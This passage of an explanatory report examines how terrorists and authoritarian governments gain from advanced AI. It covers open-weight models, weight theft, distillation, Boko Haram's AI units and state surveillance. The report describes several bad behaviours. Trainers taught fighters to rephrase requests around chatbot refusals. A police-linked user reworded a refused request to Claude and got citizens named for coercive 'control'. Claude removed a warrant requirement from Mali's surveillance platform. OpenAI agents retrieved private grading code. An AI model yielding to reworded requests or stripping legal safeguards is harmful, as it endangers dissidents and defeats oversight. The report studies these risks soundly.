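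The warning time can be longer than these figures suggest, because they count from a model's public release and its developer may have had it privately for months before then. It can also be shorter. Zhang notes that in August 2025 OpenAI found that its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of its leading closed models on a test of practical biology knowledge, so the delay measured for hacking may not hold for weapons.

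### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer loses control of an open-weight model at release, so it can reliably remove dangerous skills only before then. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro after noticing during training that the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the ability to security material mixed into the general training data and to security exercises in the later stage, where a model learns by trial and error. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

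Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each model had three attempts per task to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3% and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, solved 85.7%.

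So the cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. The cuts matter even less if an attacker can keep trying. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, an 81% success rate over three attempts would mean about 43% per attempt, and a fourth attempt would raise the total to 89%. On those assumptions, an attacker would need roughly one extra try to make up for the cuts. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the released model may never manage some of them, however often it tries. But someone with the weights and enough computing power could train it on the missing material.

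Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A model can meet that standard and still make most attackers far more capable, because most never had access to the frontier. The experiment also suggests that a developer can't easily separate hacking from programming, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to break in.

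### Stealing weights

Theft gives the thief a leading model without waiting for an open-weight equivalent. The usual reference for how well a company guards against it is *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should probably stop:

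- Level 1: amateurs
- Level 2: professional hackers looking for easy targets
- Level 3: criminal syndicates and insiders
- Level 4: routine operations by leading state hacking agencies
- Level 5: the highest-priority operations of the most capable states

RAND judged that companies could not reach level 5 by themselves at the time. Developers have set themselves lower targets. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended level 2 for models that could significantly help with weapons or cyberattacks, and up to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. The protections that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 correspond to level 3 at most, because they were meant to stop criminals, terrorist groups and most employees, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. Even if the companies met these targets, a determined major power would still have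 a fair chance of getting hold of their models.

None of the main incidents reported in 2026 is known to have exposed weights, though several came close to the companies' internal systems. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer in October on an accusation of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. The same month, eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reported that agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up, had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. Cathedral said they reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer details but no weights, and said that Cathedral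 had overstated the risk.

In a third incident, on 19 July, five of OpenAI's own agents ran commands on its research computers and retrieved private grading code, according to a company statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). A company that lets thousands of agents work inside its network has to treat them as possible insider threats too, including agents that an outsider has tricked.

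The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that none have happened, since copying weights leaves the original in place and a careful thief would hide the traces. The size of the files helps defenders because it slows a theft over a network. Sending 1.4 terabytes at 100 megabits per second takes about 31 hours, and a company that capped outgoing data at a tenth of that rate would stretch the transfer to 13 days. The cap would give staff longer to notice, but it would not stop an employee who can carry out the weights on a disk.

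Terrorists have less reason than states to attempt such a theft. If a similar open-weight model will appear within six months, a group with no deadline can wait for it. A government in a military or commercial race gains more from getting the model early, and it may want unreleased models for which no open-weight equivalent is expected soon.

### Distillation and the dispute with China

Distillation copies some of a hosted model's abilities into a new model without access to its weights, though it takes a very large number of questions. The provider can look for the accounts sending these questions, but can't take back the answers. The new model may not have the original's safeguards.

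On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anthropic had already complained publicly of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Forkast reports, and in July the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to US export-controlled Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder.

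According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. Developers do commonly distil their own large models into smaller ones, and the technique is not illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models, and the thousands of false accounts suggest that the people using them were not doing something permitted.

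People close to the dispute also disagree about how much distillation has helped. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Moonshot AI attributes the gains in Kimi K3.1 Pro to much more computing power in the last stage of training. Better detection of false accounts could lengthen the open-weight delay by months if the official is right, but it would make much less difference if the developers have mostly learned to train good models themselves.

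Distillation is of little direct use to a terrorist group. To copy a dangerous skill, the group would first have to get the hosted model to demonstrate it many times, and by then the group would probably have the help it wanted. The indirect effect matters more, because a company that distils a leading model and publishes the weights gives everyone some of that model's abilities.

Computing capacity is a clearer weakness for China. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI also estimated in November that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. The chip shortage makes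 it harder to train the next generation of models and to run very large numbers of agents. It does not seriously hinder domestic repression, because a tenth of the world's AI computing is far more than the 16,000 chips in the earlier example.

### Help from another state, or a model of one's own

A government without chips or engineers can ask an ally for access to an advanced model. If the supplier runs the model in its own data centres, it can monitor what the client does and switch the service off. Handing over the weights instead would end that control, so a client afraid of being cut off will want them, but a supplier that wants influence will prefer to keep them.

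A state that sponsors an armed group faces the same choice. Giving the group model weights is riskier than giving it rifles, because the group could copy the weights for others or use them against the sponsor. It would be safer for the state to run the operation itself and pass on the results. States with strong AI industries also have other reasons to limit which AI technology leaves the country. In October, China proposed banning the export of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting tools that find software flaws, partly because others could use them against critical infrastructure, AsiaOne reports.

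Building a leading model from scratch takes more money and experience than terrorist groups and most governments have. Few governments would need to, because they can start from open weights and train them further on their own language, laws and police records, much as Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 more training. Even a government under sanctions can download a model that is only a few months behind the best, though getting thousands of chips to run it on is much harder.

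## Terrorist groups and lone attackers

Access to an advanced model does not make a terrorist dangerous by itself. The harm also depends on how many people attempt an attack, how often they succeed and how many people die when they do. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, multiply the three:

Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that without AI someone attempts a catastrophic attack once a decade, that each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and that a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is 1 × 0.01 × 10,000, or 100 deaths per decade. Now suppose that AI raises the number of attempts to five a decade and the chance of success to 6%. The expected toll becomes 5 × 0.06 × 10,000, or 3,000 deaths per decade, which is thirty times as many even though a successful attack is no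 deadlier than before.

Even with an expected toll of 3,000 deaths per decade, most decades would pass without a catastrophe. With five attempts, each with a 6% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27%. That leaves 73% of decades without a catastrophe, compared with 99% before, so ten quiet years would be only weak evidence that the risk had not grown.

The example also assumes that the newcomers are as able as the original attackers, which is unlikely if they need AI to get started. If AI raises an experienced group's chance of success to 6%, but the four extra attempts come from novices with a 1% chance each, the expected toll is (0.06 + 4 × 0.01) × 10,000, or 1,000 deaths. This is still ten times the original figure, but most of the increase now comes from the experienced group.

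### How AI could change each term

AI could lead to more attempted attacks by helping people who would otherwise give up. Someone plotting alone used to choose between a manual, which can't answer questions, and an experienced accomplice, who might be an informer. Kempkey and colleagues argue that a chatbot combines the flexibility of the accomplice with the secrecy of working alone. The secrecy is incomplete with a hosted model, since the provider can read the conversation. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, says in DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) that lone attackers used to get support over social media from "virtual planners" in conflict zones, and that some now turn to chatbots for it.

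A chatbot might also affect whether someone wants to carry out an attack. Emily Klein works at Moonshot, an organisation that counters online extremism (not the Chinese AI company). She told DW that there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is creating more terrorists, but that it can validate people's grievances and reinforce what they already believe. If she is right, AI leads people who were already moving towards violence to act sooner.

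AI could raise the success rate of attacks by improving plans and correcting mistakes. But Kempkey and colleagues put more weight on practical experience from war zones, such as how to use a weapon under real conditions and evade countermeasures. They cite drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with 260 more in the first half of 2023. Cartel members later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones, but this training doesn't explain the increase, which came before those reports. The skills that have spread so far are also human skills rather than AI capabilities. Still, a group with veterans can act on AI advice that a novice could not use.

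AI advice changes the severity of an attack less than other aspects of it, because someone with a better plan for a bombing still uses a bomb. Attacks would become more severe if AI gave attackers access to a different class of weapon. By 2025 Ukrainian units were using software that lets one operator choose a target while a group of drones coordinates the strike. Kempkey and colleagues think attacks could become more severe if terrorists get such systems through the same channels that already give them drone skills.

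Their paper mainly asks whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of great-power war are a much smaller source of catastrophic risk than great-power war itself. As part of the answer, they judge that such conflicts probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, by three routes. The table shows how likely they think each term is to rise as AI advances. It uses British intelligence analysts' scale, on which a "realistic possibility" ranks just below "likely".

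| Route | Attempt rate | Success rate | Severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and weapons spread from war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps to plan attacks | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps groups to work together | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

These judgements concern only the direction of change, so an increase rated "highly likely" could still be very small. They also assume that capable AI reaches these groups. Confidence is lowest for cooperation between groups because nobody has yet seen AI enable an alliance that was previously impossible. Iran took four decades to build its network of armed allies through training, weapons and money, and Kempkey and colleagues can only suggest that AI might shorten such work.

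### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed evidence about an active terrorist group comes from north-east Nigeria, where Boko Haram has split into two rival factions. One of them, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), is aligned with Islamic State. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published a study of both factions on 10 July 2026, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that the study draws on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. Juelich's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026.

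The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Foreign operatives came to ISWAP's camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters from across the faction's territory attended one session. Trainers supplied laptops, set up accounts, showed commanders how to phrase requests and get around refusals, and gave further help afterwards. The rival faction also received training, through different jihadist contacts.

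Both factions then created specialist units behind the front line, HSToday reports. Their members questioned the AI systems, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they passed their questions up and waited for an answer. This arrangement lets the skill survive the death or capture of any one member. One former member told Juelich that users could type a question or ask it aloud, and called the AI "a human robot", according to ADF Magazine.

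Before attacks, the units used AI to identify captured military equipment, repair weapons and refine explosives. During attacks they asked it for tactical advice, and afterwards they reviewed what had gone wrong. One former fighter said the group had sent 200 fighters on one operation and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20. Another said AI's advice had made the group's bombs more powerful.

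The advice didn't always work so well. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," another former fighter says in Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). But when ISWAP used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches, eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

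The chatbots sometimes refused requests about weapons or attacks. Trained users then rephrased their requests, asked the foreign trainers for help or switched to another account. A safeguard that stops a lone beginner after a few refusals may therefore be much less effective against an organisation with several accounts and access to expert help.

Former members of a jihadist group may exaggerate, misremember or play down their own part. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, but says in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that getting people to talk still took a lot of trust-building. The interviewees averaged about two interviews each, which gives a researcher some chance to notice if a story changes. Former members of both rival factions described AI units and outside training, and rivals have less opportunity to agree on a story.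 The repeat interviews and the accounts from both factions are fairly good reasons to believe that the units and the training sessions existed.

The AI's effect is harder to check. A fighter can remember attending a lesson but may not know why a bomb was more powerful than the last one. The foreign trainers who taught the use of chatbots may also know a good deal about explosives and small-unit tactics, so some of the improvement could have come from them. Juelich did not measure how much AI had improved the group's abilities and does not claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. The study also didn't test whether the same evasions work against the latest safeguards.

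Even a small increase in the deadliness of attacks can cause many more deaths when a group attacks often. Kempkey and colleagues cite figures showing that about nine in ten terrorist attacks, and 98% of deaths from terrorism, occur in countries in conflict. If a group there carries out 200 attacks a year, killing five people in each, and AI makes the attacks 10% deadlier, another 100 people die every year. In the earlier example, the expected toll from catastrophic attacks without AI was 100 deaths over a whole decade. The group's additional killings would still not be large-scale misuse as defined here, because each attack remains local.

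### Cases where AI mattered and cases where it was merely present

Other records of AI in terrorist plots have grown quickly. In October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* reported that the centre had identified at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. But a count of cases doesn't show how many attacks AI made possible or worse. As chatbots become as ordinary as search engines, investigators will find them on the devices of many attackers whom the chatbots did not help. However, DW points out that security agencies often don't release details, so the public may never hear of some cases in which AI did help.

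AI gave an attacker uplift only if the attack would have gone differently without it. How much difference it made varies a good deal across the best-known cases.

| Case | Reported use of AI | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| School stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Help with writing a manifesto | Apparently none on the stabbing itself |
| Pacific Palisades fire, California, 2025 | Suspect made images of burning cities and asked about legal responsibility for a fire | Apparently none on how the fire started |
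| School shooting in British Columbia, February 2026 | Violent activity on ChatGPT | Unclear, but possibly a missed warning |
| Suspected school plot in Montreal, August 2026 | Alleged help with planning | Unknown; police arrested the suspect |
| Delhi bombing, November 2025 | Alleged research on bomb-making | Possibly some |
| Boko Haram's attacks | Explosives, weapon repair and tactics | Probably some, of unknown size |

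In the British Columbia case, the province complains that OpenAI failed to tell the police about the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT. The dispute is over whether the company should have reported warning signs it could see, so even if the complaint is justified, it would not show that AI made the shooting worse.

The Delhi bombing is the strongest example among the single attacks. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism, the non-profit behind the benchmark of 27 models, found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the city's Red Fort. India's National Investigation Agency filed its charge sheet in May 2026. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a CSIS brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, the charge sheet reportedly accuses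 the principal suspect of using YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket and mix its ingredients.

No court has yet tested the charge, and even if it is true, it would not show how much ChatGPT contributed. The suspect might have learned enough from YouTube alone, or might have failed to follow the videos and asked ChatGPT to explain them, in which case its help may have been decisive. To find out which happened, investigators would need the ChatGPT conversations, the dates of any failed tests and a comparison with the device that exploded.

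Earlier reviews found little evidence that AI made attackers more capable. Kempkey and colleagues name several American attacks in 2025 that were planned with the help of AI, including the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas and the bombing of a clinic in Palm Springs, but see limited evidence that AI improved the results. They also cite a September 2025 review by David Wells, who found no public case in which generative AI had provided an ability that would have been hard to get otherwise. Wells described terrorists' use of AI as mostly improvised and experimental. Juelich's interviews contradict that description, at least for Boko Haram, but Juelich doesn't claim that the group gained anything it could not have got elsewhere.

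### Aum Shinrikyo and the limits of knowledge

Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill without limit but did not come close to its goal, which suggests that terrorists lack more than knowledge. The cult had thousands of followers, including numerous scientists and engineers, as well as its own laboratories and wealth that some estimates put at around $1 billion. For several years, the Japanese police did not stop it.

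The cult nevertheless failed repeatedly. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, but as far as investigators could later tell, nobody fell ill. The bacteria it released in 1993 were a harmless strain. Its chemical programme was more effective, and in June 1994 the cult killed eight people by releasing a nerve agent in the city of Matsumoto. Members rushed the March 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway because they expected a police raid, and they used an impure product and a crude method of release. The attack killed thirteen people but could have killed far more.

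In terms of the formula, Aum Shinrikyo made many attempts, few succeeded, and those that did caused far less damage than it intended. The question for AI is why the group did so badly despite having so many advantages.

Some of Aum Shinrikyo's failures came from mistakes that an expert adviser might have caught, such as not realising that an agent was harmless. A present-day model without safeguards could plausibly have helped, since correcting major errors was one of the clearest benefits to novices in the computer-based biology trial. Such help is especially valuable to terrorists because they work in secret. Aum's scientists could not show their failed work to an outside specialist without risking exposure, but a group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can ask it anything without that risk.

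Other failures came from a lack of practical skill in production and release. A model can describe a technique and comment on the results, but someone still has to carry it out. In the laboratory trial, novices with AI were no more likely to finish than those without it. Trained scientists might have gained more from the same advice, which is a reason to worry more about a group that has them, as Aum Shinrikyo did, than about a novice who uses AI.

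The third set of problems involved leadership and time. The cult's leader set its aims, and followers who depended on the leader's approval had little reason to report bad news. By 1995 the police were close to raiding the group. AI might have saved the group some time, but it could not have stopped a raid or made the leader listen to bad news.

A lack of knowledge was one of several obstacles for Aum Shinrikyo, and probably a larger one in its biological work than in its chemical work. The cult had members with scientific training but still made basic mistakes, either because they had trained in the wrong specialities or because nobody acted on what they knew. An AI model would have fixed the first problem more easily than the second. However, one cult is a very small sample, and a better-run group with the same resources might have killed many more people even without AI.

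### Why terrorists may stay with guns and bombs

Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to change terrorism gradually, partly because most terrorist groups are short of money, time and safe places to work. If a new type of bomb fails to explode, the group has wasted resources and embarrassed itself. Testing the bomb reduces that risk but gives the police more chances to notice. Few members are scientists, and many groups are too divided to run a long technical project.

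Old methods also work well enough. Guns and several kinds of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group can either carry out a shooting with a 70% chance of killing ten people or spend the same money on a biological project with a 0.5% chance of killing 1,000. The shooting has the higher expected toll, seven deaths against five. If AI tripled the biological project's chance of success, its expected toll would rise to 15, but it would still fail 98.5% of the time. A group that needs publicity this year to keep its recruits and donors might well choose the shooting anyway.

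Terrorists adopt new technology, but usually after others have made it cheap and reliable. The September 11 attacks combined two old tactics, hijacking and suicide terrorism. Islamic State used commercial social media better than most governments. In 2023 the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba used a drone to drop one of its members into Punjab. Byman and Subrahmanian expect terrorists' use of AI to follow this pattern, mostly affecting propaganda, recruitment, fraud and day-to-day organisation, and making less skilled attackers modestly more competent.

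Most groups also have political reasons not to kill indiscriminately. They depend on a population for recruits, money and shelter, and an epidemic would not spare that population. Byman and Subrahmanian apply this even to Islamic State, which was extremely violent but still had supporters it did not want to harm. State sponsors restrain the groups they support too. They generally prefer attacks that they can deny and that will not start a war with a stronger country. A group with advanced AI might also develop abilities that its sponsor does not want it to have.

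Finally, violence is hard to carry out. Attacks fail because people panic, make mistakes or can't get what they need. Kempkey and colleagues agree that these barriers have mattered more than a lack of information.

This argument explains well why catastrophic terrorism has been so rare, and much of the recent evidence fits it. Boko Haram used commercial chatbots to improve the kinds of bombs and raids it already knew. Dass similarly expects many more attacks that involve AI in some way, but not attacks that succeed because of it.

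But the caution that Byman and Subrahmanian describe is partly a response to the risks of trying new methods, which AI may reduce. A group that can find a design flaw by asking a model needs fewer dangerous tests and fewer specialists who might reveal its plans. A group may also accept more failure than their theory predicts. ISWAP, for example, lost 18 fighters who were learning a motorcycle stunt, even though the method was unproven.

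Terrorists can also adopt AI quickly. Foreign trainers were teaching Boko Haram's commanders to use it in 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT's release. If terrorists wait until a technology is cheap and widely available, that wait is now only months because of open-weight models. Byman does not dispute the Nigerian findings, and wrote in an editor's note to Juelich's December article that Boko Haram had used AI to "make itself more deadly".

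### Who wants mass death

The argument about supporters and donors doesn't apply to attackers who have neither. Byman and Subrahmanian themselves see a bigger danger from cults, and from individuals who want mass casualties or the end of the world rather than political change. The FBI classes some of them as "nihilistic violent extremists", whose crimes stem mainly from hatred of society and a wish to make it collapse through indiscriminate chaos. Many of these attackers care little about how much harm they do.

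The willingness and the ability to cause mass death tend to belong to different people. Established groups have money, territory and experienced fighters, but they usually want survivors to govern or influence. A nihilistic attacker may want everyone dead but is often alone and unskilled. Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, told DW that many people being radicalised in Europe and the United States are teenagers or children. Aum Shinrikyo was unusual in having both the intention and the means.

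AI could bring together the motive and the skill for mass killing in two ways. It could give nihilists more of the skill they lack, or make mass-casualty weapons practical for an organised group that had dismissed them as too difficult. Boko Haram gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. According to The Decoder, some former members told Juelich that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, and some expressed openness to them, though this is far from evidence of a weapons programme. The interviews also don't show whether the group dropped the idea because its leaders did not want the consequences or because it seemed too difficult, which is the only one of these restraints that better AI would weaken.

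The gap is much wider for a lone attacker, because a model would have to make up for the lack of a laboratory, a team and several years of steady work, as well as missing knowledge. Kempkey and colleagues expect agents to narrow the gap, since experimental systems can already design chemical procedures and run laboratory robots. Agents can also carry out much of a cyberattack. But they cannot by themselves get past the checks on purchases of dangerous chemicals or place a device inside a guarded building. Kempkey and colleagues consider agents least developed at this last stage, deployment.

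Refusals by hosted models are a less dependable barrier than those physical obstacles. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed a later terrorism safety test by Tech Against Terrorism. A lone attacker who wants mass death can therefore probably find a model that will give advice, but would still have to obtain the materials and do the work. For now, a small organised group with some scientific training, Aum Shinrikyo's ambitions and no supporters to lose is a more plausible source of catastrophe than a teenager with a chatbot or an insurgent army that hopes to rule.

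## What AI gives an authoritarian government

An authoritarian government has resources that most terrorists lack, but it depends on many people to watch the population, make arrests and, in a crisis, fire on crowds. AI could take over part of this work, so the government would rely on fewer people who might do it badly or refuse.

### The labour of repression

In a country of 25 million people who each send 40 messages a day, the government would need 200,000 censors, each reading 5,000 messages a day, to read all one billion. Without AI, a government can closely watch only part of the population and has to rely on everyone else's fear of informers. If the messages average ten words and a small language model can read a million words for 20 cents, which is a rough assumption, reading them all would cost $2,000 a day.

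Soldiers, police and officials may also refuse orders. If a crackdown takes 100 units, and each independently has a 2% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If machines let ten units do the same work, that chance falls to 18%, and the ruler can pick the ten most loyal. One refusal may not stop a crackdown, but it can show other units that refusing is possible. People can also resist quietly, as when an informer leaves a neighbour out of a report or a censor lets a joke through.

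### What AI could take over

Reading everyone's messages is only useful if the government can tell which ones matter. Suppose one person in 10,000 is planning a protest, or 2,500 people in a country of 25 million, and a system correctly identifies 99% of planners and 99% of everyone else. It would flag 2,475 planners, along with about 250,000 people who are planning nothing. Only about 1% of the people flagged would be planners, and the police could not question everyone on the list.

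A despot can tolerate far more errors than a court in a free country would accept. The police might visit only the people with the highest scores, or a computer might block train tickets for all 250,000. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites reports that China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system used in Xinjiang, continuously checks for behaviour that supposedly signals instability, and that officials have sometimes acted on its uncertain predictions.

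Propaganda and censorship also take skilled labour. With AI, a ministry could send different messages to pensioners, students and soldiers without hiring a writer for each group. It could delete critical posts before many people had seen them.

Automated force is the most speculative use. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* predicts that AI will help regimes automate violence. The nearest documented case involves a small team of Russian freelancers whom Anthropic banned in 2026. They were building software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They had tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards. The freelancers were preparing for the war in Ukraine, but Anthropic does not consider them part of the Russian state.

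| Use of AI | Whose work it replaces | Documented | Still projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading communications | Analysts and informers | Interception across a whole country; AI reports on selected people | Close reading of everything that everyone writes |
| Predicting dissent | Informers | Risk flags that lead to police action | Reliable forecasts of who will protest |
| Tailored propaganda | Writers and translators | Mass production of posts and articles, many with few readers | Messages that change a whole population's mind |
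| Censorship | Reviewers | Deletion within seconds, with human help | Censorship without human reviewers |
| Force | Soldiers and police | Software for autonomous drones, tested in simulation | Machines that put down protests |

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence on whether AI helps a government keep control is about facial recognition and mostly predates chatbots. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. The database included 28,023 contracts between facial-recognition companies and the police or other security agencies.

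Local governments bought more of this technology after unrest. An increase of about 18 unrest events (one standard deviation) in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, led to roughly 0.7 more security contracts (0.20 standard deviations) in the next quarter.

Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but has no obvious direct effect on what the police buy. They predicted local unrest from 18 weather measurements, combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. With these predictions, the estimated effect of unrest on purchases rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations, or about 1.2 to 1.3 contracts.

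It is harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because restless places buy the most AI and may therefore look as if AI causes unrest. The study's solution was to ask whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police already had more AI. In simplified form, the model is

Unrest = *β*₁ × AI + *β*₂ × weather + *β*₃ × (weather × AI) + other factors

Here "AI" is the amount that security agencies had bought by the previous quarter, and "weather" measures how much the weather favoured unrest. *β*₂ was positive, so favourable weather brought more unrest, but the increase was smaller where the police had more facial recognition, because *β*₃ was negative. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not reduce the increase, which suggests that the effect came from policing rather than from a city being richer or more modern.

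Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is direct evidence that AI can replace some of the people a government needs to control its population, though it doesn't show that a government could do without loyal police in a crisis.

The unrest figures come from news reports, and China censors its press. Beraja and colleagues argue that the censors have generally left local unrest alone, and they found very similar levels of unrest in counts from Radio Free Asia. Preventing some protests that depend on the weather is a much smaller achievement than preventing a revolution, and the researchers warn against concluding that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

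### State use of language models

Language models extend automation from recognising faces to reading and writing. In *The party's AI*, a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) found that AI now does much of the work of online censorship in China. But more than 100 job advertisements for censors showed that companies still need people for cultural and political judgement. Chinese law requires companies to censor their own services, so Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built advanced censorship systems, which they also sell to smaller firms.

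Ryan and colleagues report that the Chinese government is also pushing courts to let AI recommend judgments and sentences. It supports models that can monitor the Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean languages, because most commercial models handle them too poorly. Until now, a shortage of police who understand these languages may have given their speakers some protection. According to CNN, the study also describes systems that predict public demonstrations and monitor the moods of prison inmates.

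Some evidence shows only that officials want a capability. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system to warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. The system would compare transport bookings with police records. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built it.

The cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 are further advanced. In Mali, a single consultant with a subscription used Claude to design a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, work that would normally take a team of engineers. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It can collect calls and texts, recognise a speaker's voice on different SIM cards and write a dossier on any phone number.

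Chinese offices have used AI more for analysis. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), a religious affairs intelligence operation that once had many teams of analysts now has one office, which uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. This saves a lot of labour, but the number of investigations doesn't show how many are accurate or lead to action against anyone.

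Surveillance in Iran appears to be more selective. One organisation that used Claude claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year, in a country of roughly 90 million. It also had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets, from which it named 39 opposition accounts.

Claude refused some of these requests, including one from a user linked to a Chinese police academy for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. The user reworded the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which included coercive questioning and close monitoring. A model's refusal usually delays the user by a few minutes, while a police officer who refuses an order may also warn the victim or persuade colleagues to refuse.

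Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Axios that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Almost all the published cases fit this description, with familiar targets such as exiles, religious minorities and democracy activists. However, lower costs may eventually change whom governments target, because a government that can afford only 6,000 files cannot monitor most people.

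Governments still fall back on much cruder methods. When protests spread across Iran in January 2026, the authorities killed thousands of people and imprisoned around 50,000, according to Vesteinsson (2026), in *Freedom on the Net 2026*. Some estimates of the death toll are as high as 30,000. The government also shut down nearly all internet access for 20 days. Its surveillance had not prevented a national uprising, and the government relied on men willing to shoot people to suppress it.

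Long-term trends in freedom are poor evidence of what AI has done. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors democracy, has recorded 16 consecutive years of decline in internet freedom, so the decline began long before modern language models. Its *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) attributes the latest fall in overall freedom to coups, violence against peaceful protesters and attacks on constitutional safeguards. Surveillance also doesn't always keep a ruler in power. Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh censored and watched people extensively, but a mass uprising removed it in August 2024.

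### How a government differs from a terrorist

A terrorist who asks a chatbot for help has to worry about the police, but when the police themselves are using the AI, there may be nobody in the country with both the authority and the will to stop them. Legal limits may not stop them either. Malian law requires a court order to obtain certain surveillance records, but the consultant designed the platform to get around this. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part of the platform that writes dossiers.

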